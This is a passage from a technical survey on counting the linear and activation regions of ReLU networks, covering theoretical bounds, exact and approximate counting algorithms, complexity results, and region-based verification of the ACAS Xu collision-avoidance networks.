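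These bounds are far apart even for a network that is small by current standards, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Its 300 units allow 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. For a layer of 50 units and five dimensions, r(50, 5) is 2,369,936, and the 2017 bound is its sixth power, about 1.8 × 10^38. Theorem 1 gives the same number here because no j can exceed five, so every layer keeps at least 45 active units, far more than the five dimensions to preserve. The lower bound, from folding with the extra slope, guarantees that some choice of weights produces about 2.6 × 10^32 regions. The true maximum lies between the 2017 bound and this lower bound, which differ by a factor of roughly 700,000.

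Later work has sharpened the upper bounds mainly in special cases. Hinz and van de Geer track how many regions of each dimension a layer can pass on, and obtain the earlier bounds as special cases of one matrix formula. If the input and all L layers have the same odd width n, their bound grows like 2^(L(n − 1)) as L increases. They describe this as a gain of half a dimension per layer over the estimate that Serra and colleagues derived from Theorem 1.

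*Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), which is mainly about a different kind of network, bounds the regions of a ReLU network by its number of parameters (weights and biases). With d inputs, T layers of ReLU units and at most Λ parameters, the count is at most

(1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/d!)^T × Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉),

where ⌈T/2⌉ is half of T, rounded up. The half arises because two neighbouring layers with widths m and m′ need m × m′ weights between them, so the product of their widths cannot exceed Λ. This bound covers every way of distributing the parameters, including alternately wide and narrow layers, so it is much looser for a particular architecture. Our example has 13,101 parameters, for which it gives about 2 × 10^64.

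None of these formulas gives the number of regions in a particular trained network. Finding that number requires counting the regions, which Stargalla and colleagues show is hard under all six definitions of a region. Even for one layer of ReLUs, exact counting is #P-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The hard cases must be arrangements that are not in general position, since Zaslavsky's formula immediately gives the count for those that are. With two or more layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is hard, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can approximate the number even to within an exponential factor.

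### Networks with random weights

The folding construction requires carefully chosen weights. In the 16-region example, the first layer's output crosses each of the second layer's three switching values four times. Those 12 crossings and the first layer's three switching points make the 15 borders between regions. Most of these borders would vanish if the slopes of the first layer's output did not cover the whole range from 0 to 1, or if the second layer's units switched outside that range.

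Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, add random noise to a sawtooth network due to Telgarsky, which makes 2^n teeth with only 3n + 4 units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that sufficiently small changes to the weights never reduce the number of linear regions, so a random draw has some chance of producing a highly folded network. Both observations are right, but the changes may have to be very small, and Montúfar and colleagues concede that the chance of drawing such a network may also be very small.

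Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment through the input space is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, so depth affects this average only through the number of units. A new region begins wherever some unit's sum crosses zero. For one unit to create many regions, its sum would have to swing back and forth across zero repeatedly. If the sum changes at a moderate rate and the bias is random, we should expect only a few crossings per unit of length, whichever layer the unit is in.

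Their second paper of that year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extends the result to any number of inputs. It assumes that no two connections share a weight, and makes four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

- The weights have a joint probability density, so no particular combination has positive probability.
- The same holds for the biases, even when all the weights are known.
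- No unit's sum changes too fast with the input. At every input, the average of the m-th power of its gradient's length is at most K^m, for a fixed constant K and every m.
- The biases do not crowd around particular values. The joint density of any k of them, given everything else, is at most B^k for a fixed constant B.

Take a network with N units and d inputs, where N is at least d, and any sufficiently large cube of inputs. The average number of activation regions in the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is then at most

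(T × N)^d / d!

where T depends only on K and B. If N is at most d, the bound is 2^N. For the whole input space Hanin and Rolnick expect an average of about N^d/d!, which is what a single layer with N units would have. They support this figure with a heuristic argument and experiments, but do not prove it. The argument is that, with the usual choice of starting weights, the borders inside a region look statistically alike in every layer, so a unit in the sixth layer adds about as many regions as one in the first.

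For five inputs and six layers of 50 units, 300^5/5! is about 2 × 10^10, roughly the same as r(300, 5), the number of regions for one layer of 300 units. The proven bound is larger because it includes the volume of the cube and a factor of T^5, which for T = 10 multiplies it by 100,000, but it is still far below the architecture's maximum. At a million tests per second, a tester who already had one input from each region would need less than six hours to test 2 × 10^10 regions and about 6 × 10^24 years to test 1.8 × 10^38.

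More recent estimates also suggest that depth does little to increase the number of regions. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports averages over several random seeds for networks with 256 units. Those with two layers of 128 units have about 4,400 regions and those with four layers of 64 have about 3,300, although the maximum is far higher for the four-layer architecture.

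These results might not hold during training, because the weights change and nothing guarantees that K and B stay bounded. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions during training, mostly on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the networks began with about as many regions as they had units. The count dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2 and again changed little.

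They also tried tasks where having many regions should help. In one, networks with three layers of 32 units memorised random labels for random points in the plane over 2,000 passes. The scaling predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the networks started at about that number. The count rose as they memorised more points, but only by a small factor, and when the task became too hard, training failed without a large increase in regions. The 2017 bound for this architecture is 529³, or about 148 million. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training does not produce folding. However, all the counts come from lines and planes, and the theory predicts very different numbers for the full space of images.

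### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers. In such a layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same weights, called a filter, to different patches. Hanin and Rolnick proved their theorem only for networks without shared weights. They believe similar results hold for convolutional networks but have not checked the details.

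Weight sharing also usually keeps the hyperplanes out of general position, so Zaslavsky's formula overcounts the regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum for one convolutional layer. Its smallest example has three inputs in a row and filters that read two neighbouring inputs at a time. Each filter produces two units, one for the first and second inputs and one for the second and third. With k filters, the maximum number of regions is k³ + k² + k + 1.

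Zaslavsky's formula counts the sets of at most three hyperplanes that share at least one point. Three units that read the same two inputs have borders that generally share no point, so those sets are not counted. With eight filters there are 16 units, and r(16, 3) = 697 includes every set of at most three. Each of the two patches has C(8, 3) = 56 sets of three units to subtract, which leaves 697 − 112 = 585 regions and matches the cubic formula. The 16 units have 65,536 conceivable activation patterns.

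For a given number of units, convolution reduces the number of regions, though only by 16 per cent in this example. It increases the number of regions per parameter, because many units share each weight. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a convolutional network can have many more regions than a fully connected one with about the same number of parameters, inputs and layers.

For networks with several convolutional layers, the paper gives only upper and lower bounds. For a network with four inputs, two filters in the first layer and eight in the second, the maximum number of regions lies between 4,680 and 819,115. When two billion random inputs were run through such networks with random weights, the largest number of regions found was 4,822. Sampling can miss small regions, but a count so close to the lower bound fits the pattern in fully connected networks. The formulas don't cover pooling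 layers or padding, which practical image classifiers often use.

### Thousands of inputs

Hanin and Rolnick's counts are surprisingly low compared with the maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. For a tester, the exponent that matters is the number of inputs, d. When a random network has many more units than inputs, doubling the number of units, N, multiplies N^d/d! by 2^d, which is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five, and about 10^236 for 784.

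When a network has fewer units than inputs, the random-network bound is 2^N for N units, which is just the number of possible activation patterns. Hanin and Rolnick found only about a hundred regions along a typical line for a digit network with three layers of 32 units. But the network has far more regions in its full 784-dimensional input space, where the first layer defines 32 hyperplanes. With almost any weights, trained or random, all 2^32 patterns of that layer occur, so the network has at least 4.3 billion activation regions. The bound for all 96 units is 2^96, about 8 × 10^28.

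Convolutional networks can also have a very large number of regions. Xiong and colleagues show that for a single convolutional layer that reads every input, the maximum number of regions grows like the number of filters raised to the power of the number of inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that exponent is 150,528, because each pixel has three colour values.

Many of these regions contain only meaningless pixel patterns, which a tester would be happy to skip. The bounds depend on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, not on which images a camera could produce, so they cannot identify these regions.

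## Digit classifiers whose regions were counted exactly

Serra and colleagues were the first to count the activation regions of trained networks exactly. They used MNIST digit classifiers with two layers of ReLUs and ten outputs, one per digit. The two layers had 22 units in total, split in each of the 21 possible ways, from 1 and 21 to 21 and 1. They trained ten networks for each split, 210 in all, for 20 passes through the data, and then counted the regions that contain at least one input with all its pixel values between 0 and 1.

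A network with 22 units has 2^22 = 4,194,304 conceivable patterns. A simple program could solve one LP per pattern to check whether any input satisfies that pattern's inequalities. Serra and colleagues instead expressed all the patterns in a single problem, so a solver could discard impossible ones in groups.

### One problem for all patterns

Their tool is a mixed-integer linear program, which is an LP with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each unit has a binary variable z, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. It also has an output h and a mirror-image output g, which is positive when the unit's sum is negative. If the sum is s, the constraints are

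s = h − g

h ≤ M × z

g ≤ M × (1 − z)

h ≥ 0, g ≥ 0, and z is 0 or 1,

where M is a constant at least as large as s can be in either direction. If z is 1, the third line forces g to be 0, so h equals s and s cannot be negative. If z is 0, the second line forces h to be 0, so s cannot be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce a ReLU exactly without using a maximum.

M must be finite, so the inputs must be bounded, as pixel values are. M should also be small, because the solver temporarily lets z take fractional values to identify patterns it can discard, and a large M then permits many combinations of s and h that no ReLU produces.

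Serra and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each unit from the limits of the previous layer. The three-unit network from earlier has a = max(0, x), b = max(0, 1 − x) and c = max(0, 4a + 2b − 3). If x lies between −1 and 2, a and b can each reach 2, so the calculation gives c a limit of 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 − 3 = 9. But a and b reach 2 at opposite ends of the range, and c never exceeds 5. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) finds the exact limit by solving a smaller mixed-integer program for each unit.

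The solver works through a tree of cases. It sets one z to 0 and then to 1, does the same with another z inside each case, and so on. If the LP for a partly fixed pattern has no solution, the solver drops every pattern that completes it. In the six-neuron network, for example, a, b and c cannot all be inactive, so a single LP eliminates eight patterns. A solver normally stops once it has proved that a solution is the best. Serra and colleagues use the one-tree approach, which continues the search in the same tree and collects further solutions. Each new combination of zeros and ones is another region.

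At a border, s is 0, so h and g are both 0 and z can take either value. In the network with units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), for example, the solver could set both binary variables to 1 at x = 0, although no input makes both units active. To exclude this false pattern, Serra and colleagues add a variable that cannot exceed the output of any active unit, and have the solver maximise it. The variable can't rise above 0 for the false pattern, and they count only patterns for which it can be positive. As Stargalla and colleagues note, the program counts activation regions, including those like the single point x = 0.

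### Counts and running times

For each pair of widths, Serra and colleagues plotted the average, lowest and highest count among the ten networks, together with the upper bounds. With 784 inputs, the bound from their Theorem 1 is r(22, n₁), where n₁ is the width of the first layer. For two layers of 11 units, this bound is 2,449,868, or 58 per cent of the conceivable patterns. The measured counts varied with the widths in much the same way as the bound. As the bottleneck effect predicts, moving units from the first layer to the second did not have the same effect as moving them the other way.

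The table gives the bound for eight of the 21 configurations. The last column gives the median time to count the regions, as a multiple of the time for widths 1 and 21.

| First layer | Second layer | Upper bound | Relative counting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1,794 | 9 |
| 5 | 17 | 35,443 | 400 |
| 8 | 14 | 600,370 | 8,500 |
| 11 | 11 | 2,449,868 | 62,000 |
| 15 | 7 | 4,084,248 | 175,000 |
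| 19 | 3 | 4,194,050 | 450,000 |
| 21 | 1 | 4,194,303 | 70,000 |

The slowest configuration took about 450,000 times as long as the fastest. Dividing each time by the bound reduces this spread to a factor of about 20, which suggests that the time depends mostly on the number of regions.

The last row fits less well, because the time falls while the bound barely changes. Part of the reason may be that these networks had far fewer regions than their architecture allows. Serra and Ramalingam used the trained weights to compute a tighter upper bound that accounts for units that cannot switch within a given region. For widths 21 and 1, this bound closed 98.3 per cent of the gap between the architecture's bound and the exact count. For the more evenly divided networks, with at least eight units in both layers, it closed no more than 1 per cent, so it was little help in estimating the count.

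### Estimating the count by repeated halving

Counting regions exactly requires finding every one. Serra and Ramalingam avoid this by adapting a method for estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. They choose a few units at random and keep only the activation patterns in which an odd number of those units are active. This parity constraint should remove about half of the patterns. If some patterns usually remain after 18 such constraints, there were probably at least about 2^18 to begin with.

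Their algorithm, MIPBound, starts the solver on the mixed-integer program. Each time the solver finds a pattern, MIPBound adds random parity constraints until one excludes that pattern, and the solver then looks for another. When no patterns are left, MIPBound records how many constraints it added and starts again with the original program.

Suppose that after r constraints at least one pattern was left in a share 1/2 + δ of i runs, where δ is positive. The network then has more than 2^(r − 1) regions with a probability of at least

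1 − (e^(2δ) / (1 + 2δ)^(1 + 2δ))^(i/2).

Serra and Ramalingam chose enough runs for this probability to reach 99.5 per cent if patterns survived in every run. The formula gives 28 runs. They reported the largest lower bound that had a probability of at least 95 per cent. For example, if patterns survived 18 constraints in 25 of the 28 runs, the probability that the network had more than 131,072 regions would be 97 per cent. If they survived in only 24, the probability would be just under 95 per cent, and Serra and Ramalingam would have to report a lower bound smaller than 131,072.

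Parity constraints on more units split the patterns more evenly and give better bounds, but they take more computation because a constraint on k units generally requires 2^(k − 1) linear inequalities. Serra and Ramalingam used constraints on two to five units.

MIPBound was tested on the same 22-unit networks, and its lower bounds were of similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts. It was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting for networks with many regions, but exact counting could be faster for networks with fewer than about 4,000. A tester can use such an estimate to tell that a network has too many regions to list, but not to choose one test input per region, because that requires the list.

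### Listing the regions layer by layer

Stargalla and colleagues cite 14 papers with algorithms that list or count regions exactly. Several of these algorithms start in one region and repeatedly cross a border into a neighbouring one. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024), Drammis, Berwick and colleagues instead work through the network's layers, which makes the job easy to divide among many processors.

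The program first solves an LP for every possible pattern of the first layer. If the layer has no more units than the network has inputs, nearly all of these patterns usually occur, so few of these LPs are wasted. Each LP that has a solution provides a witness, meaning one input from the region. The borders of the second layer are straight inside the region, and the program adds them one at a time. The witness already lies on one side of the new border, so the program only needs an LP to check whether the region has any points on the other side. If it does, the region splits in two and the new part gets its own witness.

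The six-neuron network shows how this saves work. In the quarter where p and q are both positive, units c and d are both active at the witness p = q = 0.1. One LP finds points where c is inactive, which splits the quarter into two regions. Another LP in each region finds points where d changes state, so three LPs find all four cells. In the cell where c and d are both inactive, the sum of e is −4 everywhere, so the LP for e finds no points where e is active and the cell is not split.

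Each region requires roughly one LP per unit, so the total time is proportional to the number of regions times a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Drammis and colleagues confirmed this on 27 networks trained to recognise 15 classes of handwritten characters from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. The networks had two layers of 11, 13 or 15 units each, and the images measured 14, 21 or 28 pixels on each side. Adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten, while image size had less effect.

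The largest count, over a hundred million regions, must have come from a network with two layers of 15 units, since Theorem 1 allows at most 38,754,732 regions for two layers of 13. It allows 614,429,672 for two layers of 15, so this trained network had more than 16% of the maximum. The low-dimensional networks in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, by contrast, stayed far below their maximum. This high share fits the pattern for networks with more inputs than units. Drammis and colleagues knew of no earlier exact enumeration on networks as large.

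They used 99 processors, which made the computation about a hundred times faster for the smallest networks than using one. For one network with two layers of 15 units, the program examined 32,768 first-layer patterns and took an average of 43 seconds for each. That is 392 hours of processor time, or about four hours if 99 processors share the work equally. The time per pattern varied widely. Patterns with more active units took longer because the second layer divided their regions into more pieces. This is the same bottleneck effect, but within a single network.

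If the number of regions kept growing at the same rate, a network with two layers of 25 units would have 100,000 times as many regions as one with two layers of 15, and the same 99 processors would need about 45 years to list them.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Stargalla and colleagues' proof that exact counting is #P-hard, even for one layer, connects regions to a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Take a triangle, label its corners 1, 2 and 3, and build a network that adds up three units, one per side:

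max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₁ − x₃).

For each side of the triangle, an activation pattern records which of the two inputs is larger. Two of the eight patterns are impossible because they would require x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse. The other six correspond to the six possible orderings of three numbers. In the same way, any graph gives a network with as many regions as there are ways to put an arrow on every edge without creating a cycle. Counting those ways is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. It is unknown whether a fast algorithm could estimate the number of regions of a one-layer network to within a polynomial factor.

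With more layers, a network can encode a logical formula directly. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Wang proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than K regions, but only for networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two hidden layers and K = 1.

One of their examples encodes the formula "not x₁, and x₁ or x₂", which is true only when x₁ is false (0) and x₂ is true (1). The network outputs

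max(0, ε − D − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)),

where ε is a small positive number and D is the sum of each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is closer. ReLUs in the first layer can compute D. The last two terms are penalties for violating the two parts of the formula. At (0, 1), D and both penalties are zero, so the output is ε. Everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of that point, the output is 0. If no assignment satisfied the formula, the output would be 0 everywhere and the network would have one linear region. So anyone who can tell quickly whether a network has a second linear region can also tell quickly whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

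For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues adjust the construction so that each satisfying assignment of the formula adds exactly 2^n linear regions, where n is the number of inputs. The network then has 1 region if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least 1 + 2^n otherwise. Approximating the count is therefore also hard, because even a very crude estimate would distinguish the two cases.

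The results for two or more layers apply to regions defined by the network's function, such as linear regions, but not to activation regions. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial, because a single first-layer unit with a non-zero weight is enough to create a second. For a tester who uses activation patterns, exact counting is therefore still #P-hard, but the proof that approximation is hard doesn't apply.

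Memory is less of an obstacle than time. A program can go through the conceivable activation patterns one at a time, solve an LP for each and keep only a running total, but every extra unit doubles the number of LPs. Stargalla and colleagues prove that for three of the six definitions, a computer can count the regions using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

These theorems concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm is fast on every network, and their proofs use networks whose weights encode graphs and logical formulas. Training may never produce such networks, so counting might be easier for trained ones. Serra and Ramalingam mention as an encouraging sign that any input supplies a first solution here, whereas finding one can be very hard for mixed-integer programs in general. But the worst case hardly matters to a tester who wants one input from each region,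 because even an ideal algorithm would have to output every region. The estimate of 45 years for two layers of 25 units comes from the number of regions rather than from unusual difficulty in finding them.

### Region counts and accuracy

Serra and colleagues also compared the counts with how well the networks recognised digits. Among networks with at least four units in each layer, they found initial evidence that those with more regions had lower errors on both training and test images. Networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform badly. For example, a network with 19 units in the first layer and 3 in the second can have almost as many regions as there are patterns, but all information about the image has to pass through three numbers before the network classifies it as one of ten digits.

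Drammis and colleagues likewise found that networks with more regions were more accurate, on both training and test images. In their main experiment the networks with more regions were also larger, so size alone could explain the result. They therefore trained further networks with 24 units each, arranged in one, two or three layers of equal width. Accuracy again rose with the number of regions, and the networks with fewer layers did better. This rules out the number of units as the explanation, but the narrower layers of the deeper networks could still be responsible. Whatever the cause, the result is a drawback for testing by region, because the more accurate networks would need more tests.

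Serra and colleagues caution that a network with enough regions for each training image to have its own might not generalise well to new images. The largest network that Drammis and colleagues examined had more than enough. They trained it on 36,000 images, so at most one in about 2,800 of its regions can contain a training image. To find out whether the images actually share regions, one has to run them through the network and compare their activation patterns, because the count alone isn't enough to tell.

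## Control networks small enough to check region by region

Listing every region is practical for some control networks because they take only a few measurements as input, whereas a digit classifier takes 784 pixels. Engineers can also write some requirements for these networks as inequalities, so a computer can check a whole region at once instead of a single input from it. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

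### Collision advice from five measurements

ACAS Xu originally relied on a table of advice for different sensor readings. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification tool of the same name. Developers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. According to *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), there are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

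The five inputs of each network are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, the same architecture as the earlier example, which had an estimated 2 × 10^10 activation regions with random weights. Solving an LP for each region would take far too long.

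However, the safety requirements concern only parts of the input space. Each of the ten requirements sets ranges for the inputs and a condition that the scores must satisfy within those ranges. Property 3, for example, requires that the advisory never be "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The ranges form a box in the five-dimensional input space, and only the regions that overlap this box need to be checked. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) puts the number of regions in a given set of inputs at up to 10^5 or 10^6, even for networks with only a few hundred units.

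A small box contains fewer linear regions because many units never switch inside it. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes using linear programs before the search to find which first-layer units have a border that cuts through the box, so that the search can ignore the others. The check is then repeated for the next layer inside each region of the previous layer.

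### One linear program per region

Inside one region, all five scores are affine functions of the inputs. Property 3 fails at an input if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four. To violate the property, an input in the region must satisfy 300 inequalities for the activation pattern, ten for the sides of the box, and four that compare the scores. An LP solver either finds an input that satisfies all 314 or shows that there is none. If no region contains such an input, the property holds for every input in the box.

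This works even in regions where some inputs pass and others fail, like those of the six-neuron alarm. If a region contains a failing input, an LP will find one, however small the failing part is. When the requirement is a single limit on an affine output, the LP finds the worst input in the region. If that input passes, so do all the others, so it in effect represents the whole equivalence class.

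Solvers can still make mistakes. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) gives an example from property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest of the five scores. Reluplex reported a violation for one network, but at the input it gave, the "clear of conflict" score was the lowest. Running the network once on that input exposes the false alarm, but there is no equally quick check for a false proof of safety.

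### Marching from one region to the next

We still have to find the regions. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), starts in one region and spreads out from there:

1. Run the network on an input in the box and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern, scale them so that they are comparable, and delete duplicates.
3. Take each remaining inequality a·x ≤ b in turn, remove it, and maximise a·x subject to the others. If the maximum is no more than b, the inequality is redundant. Otherwise it is essential, meaning that the region has a face there.
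4. Cross each face by changing the state of the unit that switches on it. Add the resulting pattern to a list unless it is already there or the search has already visited it.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose the march through the six-neuron network begins in the strip where every unit except b is active. With p = x₂ − x₁ as before, the inequality for e is p < 6/5 and the one for d is p < 4/3. The inequality for e is essential because p could rise to 4/3 without it, while the one for d is redundant because p < 6/5 already implies it. The strip has three faces, which belong to a, b and e, and crossing them leads to three neighbouring regions. Because every face has a region on its other side, the march never reaches any of the network's 44 empty patterns.

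Sometimes several units change at one face. For example, a later unit that outputs max(0, a) switches wherever a does. Vincent and Schwager prove which units can change at a face and how to set them. They also prove that the march reaches every region, since every region can be reached from any other by crossing faces.

In the worst case, step 3 needs one LP per inequality, or about 300 for each region of an ACAS Xu network. A preliminary check that draws a box around the region needs less computation and can identify up to 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities.

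RPM finishes one region before starting the next, so it can stop as soon as it finds a failure. The face-lattice method works through the network layer by layer and can't give a result until it has finished the last one. For each polyhedron it keeps a list of the corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and when a unit's border cuts the polyhedron, it divides these faces according to which side their corners are on. Vincent and Schwager compared the two methods on property 3 for four of the networks, along with Reluplex and its successor, Marabou. Each program used one processor core, and the times are in seconds.

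| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | Unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | Safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | Safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM found failures in the two unsafe networks almost immediately. For the two safe ones it had to visit every region in the box, and the face-lattice method was about twice as fast.

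The face-lattice method also settled properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, using eight processors. Every network satisfied property 1, but 39 violated property 2, three violated property 3, and three violated property 4. Property 1 took 31,312 seconds in total, compared with 511 for property 3, because property 1's box is much larger and contains many more regions. ReluVal, a verifier that doesn't list regions, took 467 seconds for property 1 and 28,019 for property 2. The face-lattice method took 255 seconds for property 2 because it could reuse its results from property 1.

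The most useful result for a tester may be an exact description of the failures. In network N₁,₂, the inputs that violate property 2 form a union of 104 polyhedra. Every input in these polyhedra fails and every other input in the box passes, so these are the perfect classes that Hamlet and Taylor described.

Exact methods do not always finish, even on networks of this size. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), the exact analysis of property 2 did not finish on three of the networks within the limit of 48 hours per experiment.

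### The cost of extra units and extra inputs

A network with two inputs can have few regions, as in Vincent and Schwager's smaller examples. One with 20 ReLUs and random weights had 166, close to the 200 that the estimate N^d/d! gives for N units and d inputs. Another with 40 ReLUs, which they trained to predict the motion of an oscillator, had 248, far below the estimate of 800. They chained ten copies of this network to predict ten steps ahead, and the combined network had 33,946 regions.

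*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) proves how the work of verification grows for two kinds of network. The simpler kind has a single layer of ReLUs, so each unit's border is one hyperplane across the whole input space. The proof uses a known algorithm that visits every region formed by the hyperplanes. For N units and d inputs, the number of LPs it solves grows like N^(d + 1), so doubling the number of units multiplies the number of LPs by 8 for two inputs and by 64 for five. The growth is polynomial in the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs, because each extra input raises the exponent by one.

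The other kind is the two-level lattice network. It computes N affine functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, so the switches all lie on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes. Apart from the time for each LP, the bound grows like N^(2d + 3), which is again polynomial for fixed d.

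Any function that a ReLU network computes can also be written as a two-level lattice, but this doesn't make every network easy to verify, because the lattice has to contain each affine function explicitly. Ferlez and Shoukry note that some deep networks have exponentially many affine functions, and that their lattice versions would need exponentially many units. The theorems therefore don't cover the six-layer ACAS Xu networks. They also don't conflict with the known result that verification is NP-complete, because the proof of that result encodes a logical formula with one network input for each variable.

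### Checking many regions at once

A verifier can often prove a property without finding the regions. It starts with the whole box and calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit's sum, layer by layer. A unit whose lower bound is at least 0 acts as an active unit throughout the box, and one whose upper bound is at most 0 is inactive throughout. The remaining units are undecided. The verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with two affine functions, one never below its output and one never above it. This gives bounds on the network's output that hold in every region of the box. If these bounds rule out a failure, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part.

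Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. It computes

max(0, x) + max(0, y − x),

and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The first unit simply outputs x, since x cannot be negative. The sum in the second lies between −1 and 1, so the unit is undecided. On that range max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, which limits the output to x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2. This can be as large as 3/2, so the proof fails.

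The second unit switches along the diagonal y = x, which is the border between the network's only two regions in the box. If we cut the box there, the output is y on one side and x on the other. Neither can exceed 1, so one cut is enough. Many verifiers would instead halve the range of x or y, but however often they did so, the part next to the corner (1, 1) would still have points on both sides of the diagonal.

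Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes cuts of this kind in larger networks. It picks an undecided unit and cuts the input space where the unit switches. In later layers it has only upper and lower bounds for the unit's sum, so there may be a third part in between where the unit is still undecided. The tool analyses each part again and keeps its earlier results for other units.

On the ACAS Xu networks, neither DCut nor ReluVal, which halves one input range at a time, needed to visit the regions one by one. DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5 per cent of cases. In one case involving property 1, it completed the proof with 17,532 verified subproblems, against 621,592 for ReluVal. In another, involving property 3, the figures were 64 and 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 per cent of cases, because it has to solve LPs to make its cuts.

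A subproblem that fixes some units and leaves others free corresponds to a partial activation pattern and can cover many activation regions. Once the verifier proves that the requirement holds throughout the subproblem, all of its inputs share the same verdict and form one class. The verifier's bounds limit how large these classes can be, so the classes depend on the requirement as well as the weights. If the requirement changes, the verifier may have to split the box differently.

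Verification has also become much faster. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2023 competition included 186 cases (four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each) and allowed 116 seconds for each. Hjort and Rezine's tool finished about nine in ten cases in under ten seconds, with an average of 0.69 seconds for those runs.

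*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) does the opposite, listing the regions first and then giving each one to a solver. Some of its networks detected a white pixel, representing an obstacle, in the lower half of a small image. For images of 5 by 5 pixels, the solver took 132 seconds on the undivided problem and about 25 seconds region by region, including the time to list the regions. For 7 by 7 pixels, it found no answer to the undivided problem within 10,000 seconds, but took about 1,400 seconds region by region.

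Their other networks multiplied several numbers together, and for these the division never saved time overall. One network with seven inputs took 0.05 seconds to verify directly and 244 seconds with the division, including 227 seconds spent listing regions. The two tasks used different kinds of solver, so the gain on the images may partly reflect how poorly the solver used there handles undivided networks. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the listing of regions a bottleneck, but each network and input space needs only one list, which can be reused for any property.

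They also found that regions differ greatly in how many inputs they contain. When they drew 10,000 random inputs for some of their networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70 per cent of them. A verifier that cannot check every region could check those first and still cover most inputs.

### Image networks with few quantities to vary

Image classifiers have far too many inputs for any of the exact methods above to cover the whole input space. But a question about an image classifier may concern only one or two quantities, such as the brightness of a picture or the position of the camera. The relevant images then form a line or a surface that passes through relatively few regions. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 3 passes through only six of the six-neuron network's 20 regions in the plane.

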